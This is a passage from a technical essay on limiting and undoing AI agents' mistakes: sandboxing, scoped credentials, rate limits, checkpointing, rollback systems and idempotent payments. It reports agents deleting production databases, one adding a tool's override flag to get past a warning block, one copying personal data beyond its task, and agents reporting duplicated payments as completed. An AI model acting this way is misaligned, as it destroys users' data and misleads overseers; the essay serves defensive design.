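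The reset affected all 22 tables. The site lost nearly 130 entries about software tools, as well as its users, reviews and likes. Prisma began rebuilding the tables from an old set of migrations that did not include two of them, so those two disappeared completely. The agent then stopped and told the developer what it had done. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other copies.

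Several separations were missing here too. The developer gave the agent access to the live database for work that it could probably have done on a copy. Prisma normally creates the shadow database itself, but many hosting companies do not allow this, so the user has to enter an address by hand (Madden, 2026, *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*). Only the text in a single field therefore separated the live database from the disposable one. The credential also allowed tables in the live database to be deleted, and the backups did not cover everything.

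The user azarapersi reported losing every table in another live database after running the same command with the same mistake (*Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, Railway support forum).

### Separating environments, permissions and backups

In December 2025, OWASP (2025), a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, released a list of the ten main risks of AI agents. The eighth, ASI08, is cascading failures. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) describes this risk as false signals that spread through automated pipelines with growing effect. OWASP defines cascading failures as "failures that propagate across agent systems", beginning with a malfunction in one agent or component, as quoted in Velida's *Preventing Cascading Failures in AI Agents*. SC Media reports that the symptoms on the list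 include rapid spread, spread from one customer's systems to another's, and feedback loops that repeat unsafe actions.

The PocketOS incident fits this definition because a wrong guess in a test environment disrupted other businesses' work. It also fits ASI03, the entry on identity and privilege abuse, because the cascade depended on an overly powerful token. OWASP's ten guidelines for ASI08 include sandboxes, minimal permissions, short-lived credentials for a single task, and limits on how fast an agent can act.

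A disposable sandbox keeps an agent's commands away from live systems by giving it separate files and databases, which the company deletes afterwards. In a sandbox with a copy of the supplier record and an imitation of the bank's interface, the invoice agent could overwrite every account number without any supplier losing money. But the sandbox must not contain anything that gives access to live systems. PocketOS's staging environment was supposed to be separate, but a single token in a file connected it to production. The harness should therefore keep live credentials out of the sandbox and block network connections that the task doesn't need. It should also supply the address of any disposable database, so that the agent cannot enter the wrong one.

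With separate credentials for test and production, a test command that the agent mistakenly sends to production fails. If the July agent had only had a password for a real shadow database, Prisma could not have logged in to the live one, and the command would have returned an error. This protection is lost if the agent can also find the live password.

Data can cross the same boundary in the other direction. Smith recounts a case described by Archit Lohokare, who runs the security company AppViewX. An agent that was asked to create a sample database for testing found a login key for a remote server and copied real personal data into a database the whole team could open.

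Limiting a credential's permissions to one task keeps a mistake in that task from affecting everything else the credential could otherwise reach. If the invoice agent could read the supplier record but not change it, the misread digit would affect only one invoice. The agent could put the new account number in a list of proposed changes, and all other runs would keep using the old one.

Credentials that expire quickly also help. Velida's agent, which answers questions about health data, uses tokens that typically expire after an hour. The PocketOS agent found a long-lived token in a file, which Crane had created for a different purpose, and it couldn't have used that token if it had expired.

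Narrow permissions cannot prevent a mistake in the task itself. The agent must be able to pay suppliers in step 6, so it can still pay the wrong one. Limiting payments to accounts already in the supplier record would stop the payment with the misread digit, but only if the agent cannot edit the record.

Keeping backups where the agent cannot delete them prevents it from destroying both the data and the means of restoring it. The backups need a different credential from the data, and deleting the data must not delete them too. Railway's copies at another site met at least the second condition. Restoring from a backup loses any work done since it was made, so PocketOS would have lost three months of work if Railway had not recovered the data. Companies also need to practise restoring their backups, because a faulty one may go unnoticed until someone needs it, as Mastiff's did.

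For the invoice agent, a single recent backup might not be enough. If it was made after step 4, it contains the wrong account number, so the company needs older versions too.

### Retries, resource pools and circuit breakers

Runs can also harm one another by using up shared capacity, even if none of them changes the others' data. Velida describes how this can start when the model provider rejects a single request because the agent has reached its usage limit. The agent tries again, and each attempt sends the whole conversation, using up more of the allowance. Eventually the user sees an error and submits the question again, which doubles the load.

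Retries work well when failures are occasional and unrelated. If each attempt has a 10% chance of failing, the first attempt and three retries will all fail for about one request in 10,000 (0.1^4). Retries work badly when the service fails because it is overloaded.

Suppose a payment service can complete 100 requests a minute and receives 120. Without retries, 20 requests fail. With up to three retries, the failed requests return and compete with new ones. If f is the share of attempts that fail, each request leads to an average of 1 + f + f² + f³ attempts. The load settles where the service can complete 100 of these attempts a minute, which gives

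120 × (1 + f + f² + f³) × (1 − f) = 120 × (1 − f⁴) = 100

and therefore f ≈ 0.64. The service now receives 277 attempts a minute, more than twice as many as before. It still completes 100 requests, and 20 still fail. The retries have not helped a single additional request succeed, because the service was already doing all it could.

In practice the result is often worse. An overloaded service slows down and may work on requests that have already timed out, so it completes fewer than 100. Other programs that use the service also get more errors and begin to retry, which spreads the overload. Retries at different levels multiply too. If the software makes four attempts each time the agent calls a tool, and the agent calls the tool four times, one action leads to 16 requests.

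Velida uses a Microsoft software library that waits longer before each retry and adds a random delay, so that programs that failed together do not all retry at the same moment. Velida also has each tool return a short message when data is unavailable, which gives the agent a clear reason to move on instead of trying again.

Separate resource pools give each group of runs its own share of capacity. If the invoice runs had a separate bank login for each group of suppliers instead of one shared login, a run that kept retrying a rejected login would lock out only its own group. The same applies to computing power and model usage. Velida's agent runs in containers that can each use only a quarter of a processor and 512 megabytes of memory, however many times the agent retries.

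Rate limits restrict how many actions an agent can take in a given time. Velida puts a limit of 100 calls a minute in a gateway outside the agent, so the agent cannot change or bypass it. If the company limits its invoice agent to 30 payments an hour and notices a fault after two hours, the fault can affect at most 60 payments. A limit on the total amount paid is also useful, since one payment can be larger than all the others combined.

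The effect of a rate limit depends on what it counts. The agent in the September report would have deleted about 468 files a second for 103 seconds. A limit of ten files a minute would have held it to about 17 files in that time. A limit of ten commands a minute might have had no effect, because one command can delete a whole folder.

A circuit breaker stops calls to a service after repeated errors. Under the default settings in Velida's library, it opens when 10% of calls within 30 seconds fail. New calls then fail immediately without reaching the service, which gives the service time to recover. After a pause, the breaker lets a trial call through and closes if that call succeeds. In the payment example, where 64% of attempts fail, the breaker would open and remove most of the extra load.

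None of these three measures would have stopped the deletion at PocketOS. It took a single call, which used little capacity, stayed well within any reasonable rate limit and succeeded. A circuit breaker also wouldn't trip on a payment to the wrong account, because that call succeeds too.

### Do added safeguards make accidents more likely?

Perrow objected that safety devices are also parts of the system. They can fail, as a newly installed one did at Three Mile Island, and they can interact with other parts in unforeseen ways. Adding them to a complex system may therefore cause accidents as well as prevent them.

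The July deletion is a similar case. Prisma uses the shadow database mainly to detect problems, including changes that might lose data, and the process that prepares this check emptied the live database. Velida's example also begins with a safeguard, the usage limit, which triggers the retries when it rejects a request. According to Madden, some database tools block a dangerous command with a warning that names the option for overriding the block. An agent trying to finish its task may add that option, and Madden attributes another incident, in which an agent dropped 87 tables, to such a warning.

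One reply is that removing a link is different from adding a device. A circuit breaker has to detect errors correctly and react in time, and someone has to choose its threshold, whereas withholding a permission from the agent requires no detection. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* responds similarly to Perrow, arguing that engineers can decouple a system instead of adding redundancy.

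Prisma's latest version, Prisma 8, partly follows this approach. Madden, writing for the company, explains that it has no command for resetting a database and no shadow database. It plans a change by comparing two recorded versions of the database's structure, without connecting to any database, so an agent cannot enter the wrong address at this stage. But Prisma 8 also adds checks, such as refusing to run a migration if the database is not at the expected version. Madden acknowledges that an agent with the database password can still connect directly and run any command, so taking away the password gives stronger protection than removing the commands.

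The distinction between removing links and adding devices is less clear for other kinds of isolation. Separate short-lived credentials need a service to issue them, and if that service stops, so does every run that relies on it. Separate backups need a copying process, which can fail without anyone noticing. Perrow's objection therefore still applies to measures that need upkeep, but it applies much less to never giving the invoice agent permission to edit bank details.

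### What isolation costs

An isolated agent may lack information it needs. An agent that can see only a test database cannot examine a problem caused by unusual live data. In the invoice example, an agent without access to earlier correspondence cannot tell whether a supplier has really announced a new bank account. Read-only access to live data avoids much of this problem, but the agent could still copy personal data somewhere it does not belong.

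Copies cost money to store and soon go out of date. Velida's agent reuses stored answers about the current day for five minutes and answers about earlier days for an hour. An invoice agent working from yesterday's supplier record could pay an account that the supplier closed this morning. Test copies that contain real customers' data also need as much protection as the original, which makes a full copy for every run expensive.

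Isolation can also slow the work. An agent may stall on a missing permission, and in an unattended run the delay can be long because nobody is there to grant it. Lohokare told Smith that people who build agents tend to grant broad access at the start to avoid such stalls. His company sells access controls, but Madden similarly observes that many developers give agents the password to their production database because it is convenient. Rate limits cause a more predictable delay. At 30 payments an hour, 200 payments take almost seven hours, and some may miss the bank's cut-off time.

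How much isolation slows the work depends on which link the company removes. If the invoice agent can read the supplier record but not change bank details, invoices that match the record go through as before. If 1% of the company's 200 daily invoices show a different account number, only two a day have to wait.

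## Saving and restoring an agent's state

Isolation can keep the misread digit out of other runs, but the run that misread it still has the wrong account number in its data. The harness can correct this by restoring the run to a checkpoint (a saved copy of its state) from before the mistake. This works only if the harness still has a checkpoint that old and the checkpoint includes everything the mistake could have changed.

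### What a checkpoint has to hold

An agent keeps its state in several places. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, list the conversation that the model receives, the full history of the run, long-term memory, the environment the agent acts on, and the cache on the server that runs the model. The environment includes both files and running programs, and the plan may be in the conversation or in a file. If the harness restores everything except one of these, the mistake can come back from there:

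| Part of the state | What it holds in an invoice run | What can happen if only this part is not restored |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | What the agent has read and decided so far | The agent still believes that the supplier has changed banks |
| Plan | The remaining steps, including the update to the supplier record | The agent makes the same update again |
| Long-term memory | Notes for later runs | A note about the "new" account misleads later runs |
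| Files | The data extracted from the invoice | The agent reads the wrong number back from the file |
| Running programs | Invoice data loaded into memory | A program writes the wrong number back to the file |
| Server cache | Stored calculations for text the model has already processed | The model acts on text that the harness has deleted |

Files and running programs have to be restored together. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) explains that restoring only the files leaves a running program with data in memory that no longer exists on disk, while restoring only the program leaves it with memory that no longer matches the files, which have changed in the meantime.

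A workflow can avoid this problem by leaving no programs running between steps. *TenonAgent* (2026) states that saved files are enough to restore the agent's state when the harness holds the conversation and the progress record, each action runs as a new program that ends before the next one starts, and anything later steps need is in designated folders. Most steps of an invoice run could meet these conditions.

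The server cache is the easiest part of an agent's state to overlook. To save time, a server can keep intermediate results from earlier text and reuse them for the next request. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, tested what happens when an application deletes part of a conversation but the server keeps these results. A model first read text that named the wrong recipient for a confidential file. The application rejected and deleted that part of the conversation, then asked the model to send the file. In 25 of 63 tests on seven open-weight models, the model sent it to the wrong recipient, although the request did not contain the deleted text. Rebuilding the cache from the remaining conversation prevented all 25 errors.

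Three of the seven models never made the mistake. The problem arises only when an application keeps using a particular session's cache. Servers that reuse a cached result only when the new request contains the same text don't have this problem. If a company cannot tell how its provider's cache works, starting a new session after each restore is an easy precaution.

The harness should also check a restored state before the agent acts on it. *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents recover from errors, compares tool outputs, database values and hashes (short fingerprints of the data) with those recorded at the checkpoint. It lets the agent continue only if they match. Shah and Kathrotia's harness compares the identifiers of the restored files, conversation, memory and cache. Recording and checking a rollback this way took a median of 15 microseconds.

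A rollback should leave some records unchanged. Shah and Kathrotia keep approvals and the audit log in a separate store that the agent cannot change. If a rollback erased the record that an approval had been used, the restored run could reuse the approval and pay the supplier twice.

### Three kinds of rollback

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep state between tasks, distinguishes three operations that people often call rollback. Rollback of internal state reverts something the agent has stored, such as a note with the wrong account number. Rollback of a workflow deals with a task that has stopped partway. If the invoice run stops after step 5, the company has to cancel the scheduled payment and correct the supplier record. Rollback of outside effects concerns things that have already happened elsewhere, such as the payment in step 6,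 and restoring a copy of the agent's state cannot reverse them.

Shared data makes even the first two harder. If the company restores this morning's copy of the whole supplier database, it also erases correct changes that other runs have made since. The harness should revert only the entries that the faulty run wrote, so it needs a record of which run wrote what. Ding and colleagues also want each action to link to the stored records it relied on. Someone who finds the wrong account number could then list every payment that used it.

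Of the 435 works in the survey, 27 (6%) had any mechanism for rollback, and none reported how often recovery succeeded or how much overhead it added. Ding and colleagues do not claim a complete count of the field, but several of their searches targeted rollback and recovery, so the low number is probably not due to a lack of searching. The 27 cover all three kinds of rollback between them, and rollback of outside effects is rarer still. The share of works with rollback rose from zero before 2025 to 9.5% in 2026.

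### AgentRewind

In August 2026, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, did measure how often recovery succeeded. Their system restores an agent's conversation and its files together, and works as follows:

1. It records every call to the model and every tool call, with inputs and results.
2. After each call, it saves the working folder in a private store outside that folder. The conversation at a model call, together with the files as they were just before it, makes up one checkpoint.
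3. When the agent seems to be stuck, it can ask for a list of up to 80 checkpoints. Each entry summarises what the agent did next and which files changed.
4. The agent chooses a checkpoint and writes a note about the failed attempt, such as which assumption proved wrong and what to try instead.
5. The system stops the agent and restores the files. It deletes files created since the checkpoint, brings back deleted ones and reverses edits.
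6. A new process rebuilds the conversation from the log without running any earlier command again. The system adds the notes from all failed attempts, and the agent continues from there.

Zhuang and colleagues tested AgentRewind on MettleBench, their own set of 82 engineering tasks. Each task has 5 to 12 requirements, which the agent cannot see as a list. When the agent submits its work, a program describes only the first unmet requirement. A run ends when the work passes or when five submissions in a row fail on the same requirement.

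They compared AgentRewind with three alternatives. "Continue" repairs the work from its current state. "Restart" begins again from the original files with notes on earlier failures. "Safety review" is the same as Continue except that a small model can block each action. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, including results from Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing benchmark of 89 tasks:

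| | MettleBench, GPT-5.4 | MettleBench, GPT-5.4 mini | Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 62.2 | 33.7 | 78.7 |
| Restart | 78.0 | 43.1 | 70.8 |
| Safety review | 34.1 | 36.2 | not tested |
| AgentRewind | 87.8 | 51.2 | 83.1 |

AgentRewind's gain over Continue on MettleBench is large, but Restart, which starts over with notes, achieves much of it. With the smaller model, the difference in completed tasks between AgentRewind and Restart was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. On Terminal-Bench, AgentRewind leads Continue by about four tasks. MettleBench probably favours rollback more because many of its tasks involve operations that destroy data, such as rewriting a project's history, although every task can be solved without rollback.

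One task shows why choosing the return point helps. The agent had to repair a program library and then produce a catalogue of image files, six of which were deliberately damaged and had to stay that way. With GPT-5.4 mini, the agent repaired the library but ran the catalogue program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the six files. Under Continue, it made new damaged files that were not identical to the originals. Restart brought the originals back but discarded the repairs, and none of 26 new attempts met every requirement. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to just before it ran the catalogue program, so it kept the repairs and recovered the files. Its note warned about the setting, and the next attempt succeeded.

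Zhuang and colleagues also removed one part of AgentRewind at a time. With GPT-5.4, success fell from 87.8% to 65.9% when the conversation was not restored, to 51.2% without the notes, and to 43.9% when the files were not restored. The last two are below the 62.2% for Continue, so an incomplete restore can be worse than none. If only the conversation is restored, the agent has no record of changes that are still in its files.

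Adapting AgentRewind to a new harness took 150 to 300 lines of code, but Zhuang and colleagues give no figures for the extra time, tokens or storage it uses. They also set no limit on steps or tokens, so some of the gain may come from the agent doing more work.

AgentRewind restores only files in the working folder. It does not save running programs and cannot undo network requests or calls to outside services. It also needs an outside check to show that the agent is stuck. MettleBench provides this check after every submission, but in the invoice example all eight steps appear to succeed, so nothing would prompt the agent to go back.

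### Saving files and processes with DeltaBox

DeltaBox also saves running programs, and does so very quickly. Dong and colleagues built it for agents that explore many possible solutions and keep returning to earlier points. On average, about 12% of a program's memory and 0.005% of its files change between two steps, so DeltaBox saves only the changes.

To save files, DeltaBox freezes the current layer of changes and puts an empty layer on top. It returns to a checkpoint by switching back to the older layers. To save a running program, it keeps a frozen copy in memory, which shares all unchanged data with the running program, and writes a second copy to disk in the background. DeltaBox saves the files and programs only when the agent has finished an action, and a restored program can act only once the matching files are in place. *Planarian* (2026) also combines a copy of the running programs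 with a copy of the files.

DeltaBox saves a checkpoint in 10.83 milliseconds, while the agent is waiting for the model's reply. Restoring one takes 1.86 milliseconds on average, or 9.29 if DeltaBox has discarded the copy in memory. On the same tasks, E2B, a widely used sandbox, needed about 1.1 seconds to save and 0.4 seconds to restore. Copying the files back and repeating every earlier command took 14 seconds. DeltaBox's speed requires more memory because the frozen copies accumulate. Without a limit on them, memory use grew 4.7-fold within 28 checkpoints.

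An invoice agent would gain little from this speed. Even at a second per checkpoint, saving after each of the eight steps would add only eight seconds to an invoice, and the agent would rarely need to restore one. Wider checkpoint coverage also doesn't make a restore safe by itself, because restoring doesn't undo the agent's effects on outside systems (*Safe to Resume?*, 2026).

### How often to save

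When saving is expensive, the harness has to balance the time it spends on checkpoints against the work it loses in a failure. Engineers who run large computing jobs use the Young-Daly rule for this. Let C be the time one checkpoint takes, M the mean time between failures and T the interval between checkpoints. Saving takes up a share C/T of the time. Each failure destroys half an interval of work on average, which is a share T/(2M). The total cost is therefore

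C/T + T/(2M)

This is lowest when the two terms are equal, which gives

T = √(2CM)

If a checkpoint takes 10 seconds and failures are two hours (7,200 seconds) apart on average, the best interval between checkpoints is √(2 × 10 × 7,200) ≈ 379 seconds, or just over six minutes. Saving and lost work then take up about 5.3% of the time. The exact interval matters little, since that share rises only to 6.8% when saving every 3 minutes and 6.4% when saving every 12 minutes. Saving only once an hour raises it to about 25%.

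The rule is common in training large models. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a training run on 504 processors. Failures came about 56 hours apart, and each checkpoint took 18 to 32 seconds. In one phase, the run saved every 81.5 minutes and lost 1.82% of its time, close to the theoretical minimum of 1.72%. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) derives the same square-root rule and reports a 48-minute interval for training Ling-1T.

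### Errors that nobody notices at once

The Young-Daly rule assumes that failures are noticed immediately, as they usually are when a processor stops. But an agent that misreads an account number keeps working, and the harness keeps saving checkpoints that contain the wrong number.

If an error goes unnoticed for a time D, the work done in that time is lost too, and the total overhead becomes C/T + (T/2 + D)/M. The best interval between saves stays the same because D does not depend on it. But with a delay of 30 minutes in the example above, the overhead rises from about 5% to 30% of the time. Finding errors sooner can reduce this added overhead, but saving more often cannot.

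Checking the work before each save can reveal errors sooner. In *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) adapt the rule for choosing the interval between saves to agents that check their work this way. In tests with GPT-6 Astra, the adapted rule correctly predicted the best interval for every cost of checking they tried, though these were tasks that a program could check, and a program did the checking.

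Suppose that each step goes wrong 1% of the time, a check takes as much work as one step and finds every error, and the agent repeats all the steps since the last checkpoint when a check fails. With k steps between checks, the average work per accepted step, measured in steps, is (k + 1)/(k × 0.99^k). Checking after every step roughly doubles the work, and checking every 50 steps adds 69%. Checking every nine or ten steps adds the least, about 22%.

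Checks miss some errors, so the harness has to keep several older checkpoints. If it saves every six minutes and an error may go unnoticed for an hour, the last ten checkpoints may all contain the error, so it needs at least eleven. Some errors may go unnoticed for longer, such as a missing payment that a supplier takes weeks to ask about. Keeping every checkpoint for 30 days would mean storing 7,200 of them, but the company can delete more of them as they age. Keeping ten from the last hour, one for each hour of the last day and one for each day of the last month leaves 64. With fewer old checkpoints, undoing an old error may also lose up to a day of work done before it.

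The harness has to choose which checkpoint to restore, and the newest is often the wrong choice. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) points out that a checkpoint can be technically perfect and still contain a document that failed a check or a plan based on outdated assumptions. The harness should therefore record which checks each checkpoint has passed and exclude any checkpoint later found to contain an error. *DART* (2026) makes the choice easier by saving one checkpoint when a subtask begins and another when its result has met a set condition. If the subtask fails, DART looks for a return point only among that subtask's checkpoints.

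### Why a restored run may fail again

Restoring a correct state does not remove the cause of the error. If the conversation, files and model are unchanged, the agent may well make the same decision. Shah and Kathrotia cite experiments with deliberately introduced faults in which blind retries repeated the same errors. This may also be why AgentRewind did so badly without its notes. Those tests set the model's sampling temperature to 0, which makes it choose the most likely continuation each time, so an unchanged conversation tends to lead to the same action. With more random sampling, the notes might matter less.

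The notes are a compromise between keeping the failed attempt in the conversation and forgetting it. The full record may lead the agent to repeat its mistakes, while a short note gives it a reason to try something different. But the agent that failed writes the note, and may misdiagnose the failure. AgentRewind adds every earlier note to each restored conversation, so a wrong diagnosis would survive later rollbacks. In a test starting from 50 runs that had already failed repeatedly, AgentRewind rescued 30% and Continue 8%, so even rollback and notes did not rescue most of them.

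The location of the fault determines what has to change before the second attempt. If the agent misread a poor scan, returning to step 2 helps only if it then uses a better scan or a different program. If the plan was wrong, the agent has to return to a point before it made the plan, or replace the plan before continuing.

A fault in the brief, the instructions for the task, is harder to correct because every checkpoint in the run contains it. If the brief tells the agent to trust the invoice whenever the invoice and the supplier record differ, the agent will overwrite the record again from any checkpoint. Restoring a checkpoint would have been enough in only 35 of Wang and colleagues' 95 failed runs, largely because of faults in plans and instructions. The company has to correct the instruction before it restarts the run, and check the other invoices the agent has handled under the same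 brief.

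## Undoing or delaying effects on outside systems

Restoring a checkpoint doesn't reverse a payment or recall an email already sent, and it also erases the agent's record of sending it. If the company restores the invoice run to a checkpoint between steps 5 and 6, the payment appears to the agent to be scheduled but not yet released, so the agent releases it a second time.

### Idempotency keys

The usual protection is an idempotency key, an identifier that lets a bank recognise a repeated request and return the first result instead of paying again. It works only if the retry carries the same key. An agent may write a new one, especially after a restore, when the first is no longer in its conversation. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ACRFence*, using the coding agent Claude Code with the model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank that recognised repeated keys. The agent paid twice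 in all 10 trials with a restore and in none of the 10 without one. Setting the model's sampling temperature to 0 does not reliably prevent this, because rounding differences in the processors can still change the text it generates.

Agents that keep their conversation history rarely change a request's key when they retry it. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live* (Li, 2026) tested nine recent models on simulated services such as billing, email and software deployment. In the tests where every service accepted keys, agents retried a slow request with its original key 432 times and never caused a duplicate. They changed the key only twice, and caused a duplicate both times. More often, they omitted the key from the first attempt. This happened in 56 cases, 68% of which ended in a duplicate.

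The harness should therefore create the key itself and save it where a restore cannot remove it. For the invoice agent, it could number each invoice on arrival and use that number as the payment key. A key based on the supplier and the amount would be worse, because two genuine invoices from the same supplier for the same amount would share it, and the bank would ignore the second payment.

The receiving service also has to support keys, and many do not. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 workflows in which a service carried out a request but its reply never arrived. Only three of the services recognised keys. Of the tasks that agents using two commercial models could complete when nothing went wrong, they completed 33% without a duplicate when the reply was lost. This rose to 97% once every service recognised keys.

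### Checking before a retry

Without keys, an agent can look at the bank's list of payments before it sends another. The six strongest models in Li's tests usually did this, and when only the reply was lost, they caused a duplicate in 0.5% of cases. But when the first request was delayed and took effect 90 seconds later, the same models caused a duplicate in 56% of cases. They checked the list, found nothing and sent the request again, and then both took effect. When the network delivered one request twice, the agent saw no error and so had no reason to check, and the duplicate rate was 74%.

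Li proves that checking alone cannot solve the problem of slow requests. When a payment request times out, it may be lost or still on its way, and the bank's list of payments looks the same in both cases until the payment appears. An agent that eventually resends every lost payment will also resend a slow one if the delay is long enough. It can avoid this only if it knows the longest possible delay and waits that long before checking.

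Waiting two minutes worked in 99% of cases when the delay was always 90 seconds. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even waiting an hour worked in only 84%, and the average task took about 50 simulated minutes. With keys on every service, agents avoided duplicates in 92% of these cases, and the average task took less than a minute.

A list that can miss a pending payment may be worse than no list. Where a service offered no way to check, the strongest models usually asked a simulated operator and caused duplicates in 13% of cases. Where they could check a list, the rate was 28% or 31%, depending on how quickly the list was updated. This comparison is rough because only one service lacked a list. An unattended run also has no operator to ask. The company may not learn of a duplicate from the agent, because the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the episodes with a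 duplicate.

Some software resends a failed request automatically, before the model sees the error. In Li's tests, this raised the overall duplicate rate to 50% because it bypassed the check the models usually made before resending.

### ACRFence's log of released effects

Zheng and colleagues surveyed 12 agent frameworks and coding tools and found user reports of repeated actions or similar problems for all 12. None guaranteed that an action would happen exactly once. Software built to resume ordinary workflows after a crash has a related limit. According to *Agent libOS* (2026), the formal proof for one such system, Durable Functions, excludes calls to outside services because repeated attempts can produce visible duplicates.

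In March 2026 Zheng and colleagues proposed ACRFence, which sits between the agent and its tools and logs every irreversible call with its arguments and result. After a restore, a small language model compares each new call with the log:

- If the calls differ only in details such as the reference or the time, ACRFence returns the recorded result and doesn't contact the bank. This is a replay.
- If they differ in substance, for example in the recipient, ACRFence blocks the call and shows the agent the earlier entry. The agent can continue only by explicitly starting a new branch of the run, called a fork.
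- If the call would reuse a single-use credential, ACRFence tells the agent that the credential has already been spent.

The log also matters for security, because someone could deliberately trigger or misuse a restore to get a second payment or reuse an old approval.

Zheng and colleagues demonstrated the problem but had not yet built or tested ACRFence. The model that compares the calls could misjudge them, and even a correct judgement may leave the effects of the first call in place. Suppose the invoice agent misread a digit and paid the wrong account. The company restores the run to step 2, and a sharper scan gives the right number. The new payment has a different recipient, so it requires a fork. The fork pays the supplier, but the first payment is still in the wrong account, and getting it back takes a separate action.

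### Sagas and compensation

Compensation is a new action that offsets an earlier one, and the idea comes from databases. A database transaction is a group of changes that take effect either completely or not at all. A long transaction can hold on to records for hours while other work waits for them. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting it into a series of short transactions, T1, T2, T3 and so on, each with a compensating transaction, C1, C2, C3. Each short transaction takes effect at once, and other work can run in between. If T4 fails, the usual way to clean up is to compensate in reverse order, so the whole sequence is

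T1, T2, T3, C3, C2, C1

According to *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, compensation establishes a consistent state, which may differ from the one that would exist if the transaction had never happened. For example, after a refund, the company's bank statement shows two transfers instead of none, and the company was without the money until the refund arrived. Li therefore counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it.

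An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so nobody can write out the whole saga beforehand. *SagaLLM* (2025) therefore saves each step's inputs, outputs and reasoning, which are used later to determine what to reverse. But it relies on a language model to find the compensating action and its inputs, and *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) warns that the model may hallucinate them. The company can avoid most of this risk by pairing each tool with a fixed compensating tool in advance. To cancel a scheduled payment, the harness would then use the payment number it saved when the agent scheduled it.

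### Which actions compensation can reverse

An action is compensable if a second action removes its effect for practical purposes. It is partly compensable if something remains, such as a fee, or if the reversal depends on someone else's cooperation. It is non-compensable if no later action can remove the effect. The invoice workflow contains all three kinds:

| Action | Class | Compensation | What may remain |
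|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule a payment | Compensable | Cancel it before release | Nothing outside the company |
| Close the ledger entry | Compensable | Reopen it | A note in the log |
| Pay the right supplier too much | Partly compensable | Ask for a refund or credit | Delay, and extra work for both sides |
| Pay a stranger's account | Partly compensable | Ask the bank to recall the money | The whole loss, if the money is gone |
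| Tell the supplier that payment is on its way | Non-compensable | None, though a correction may help | Whatever the supplier did after reading it |

Partly compensable and non-compensable actions are both irreversible, because compensation cannot fully remove their effects.

An action's class can change over time. The update to the supplier record in step 4 is compensable until another run pays an invoice using the new account number. After that, restoring the old number does not return the money.

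*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) also classifies actions by whether the system can delay them. Under this scheme, an agent can book a refundable flight at once because it can cancel the booking later, but a confirmation email has to wait until every booking has succeeded. Many actions that are impossible to undo, including bank transfers, are easy to delay.

### A safer order for the invoice workflow

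In a saga, the pivot is the step after which the run can only go forward. arc42's *saga pattern*, part of a reference on software architecture, describes placing an irreversible action before the pivot as a sequencing error. The action should either be the pivot itself or come later, as a step that the system can repeat until it succeeds. In the invoice workflow, the pivot should be the release of the payment, with everything that can be checked coming before it:

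1. The harness numbers the incoming invoice. This number will also be the idempotency key for the payment.
2. The agent reads the invoice and extracts the amount and the bank details.
3. It matches the invoice to the purchase order and searches the ledger for an earlier payment.
4. It compares the bank details with the supplier record. If they differ, the agent files a proposed change and the invoice waits.
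5. It prepares the payment, the ledger entry and the message to the supplier, all as drafts.
6. A gate compares the complete payment with the original sources and, if possible, asks the bank who owns the account. Any approval the payment needs also happens here.
7. The harness releases the payment with the saved key.
8. When the bank's records show the payment, the harness closes the ledger entry and sends the message.

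The agent only proposes a change to the supplier record, so the misread digit stops the run at step 4, before it has affected anything else. The ledger entry stays open until the bank has recorded the payment, so an accountant can still see a failed payment.

The new order of steps cannot correct an error that all the sources share. If the purchase order contains the wrong price and the supplier copied it onto the invoice, the two match, and the company pays the wrong amount.

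### Cordon

The reordered workflow requires the company to know all the steps in advance. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, June 2026) describes a system that applies a similar order to tasks in which the agent chooses its own steps. While the agent works, the system applies the agent's file changes to a private copy and holds outgoing messages and other external actions in an outbox. It also records which earlier results each change or action relied on. It then examines everything together and either commits the changes and releases the actions, or drops them all.

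Examining the actions together can reveal problems that no single step shows. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, an agent investigating an outage reads a log file containing a secret access key, summarises the file and prepares a message to the team. Each step is reasonable, but the message might reveal the key. In an invoice run, a similar check could show that the new account number in the supplier record and the one in the payment come from the same poor scan.

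Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows that each led to a harmful or forbidden action. Without protection, the agent carried out the action in all 45. Defences modelled on existing products stopped 14 in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. But the researchers built the workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon's rules cover, so the result is weak evidence of how well Cordon handles other risks.

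Rolling back took a median of 4.17 milliseconds over 15 trials, and the agent could continue correctly in all of them. Restoring files with Git, a standard version-control tool, took about 11 milliseconds but left a median of 73 differences in the files, and the work could not continue in any trial. Dropping a message that is still in the outbox is also easy, but these figures cover only local state and can't be used to estimate how long it would take to reverse a payment that has gone out.

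Holding actions back did not noticeably reduce success on ordinary tasks. On part of τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, the agent completed 90.0% of tasks with Cordon and 87.5% without, a difference that Chen and colleagues attribute to normal variation. On part of Terminal-Bench, it completed every task either way.

The effect on speed depended on what happened to the risky actions. These are the average times for the 45 risky workflows, including time spent waiting for approval:

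| | Mean task time | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Without Cordon | 25.55 seconds | – |
| Approve all risky actions | 31.35 seconds | +22.7% |
| Approve some, reject others | 31.12 seconds | +21.8% |
| Reject risky actions | 23.64 seconds | −7.5% |

Rejecting saved time because it ended some runs early. Chen and colleagues do not report times for the ordinary tasks, which would matter more to a company whose invoices are mostly correct.

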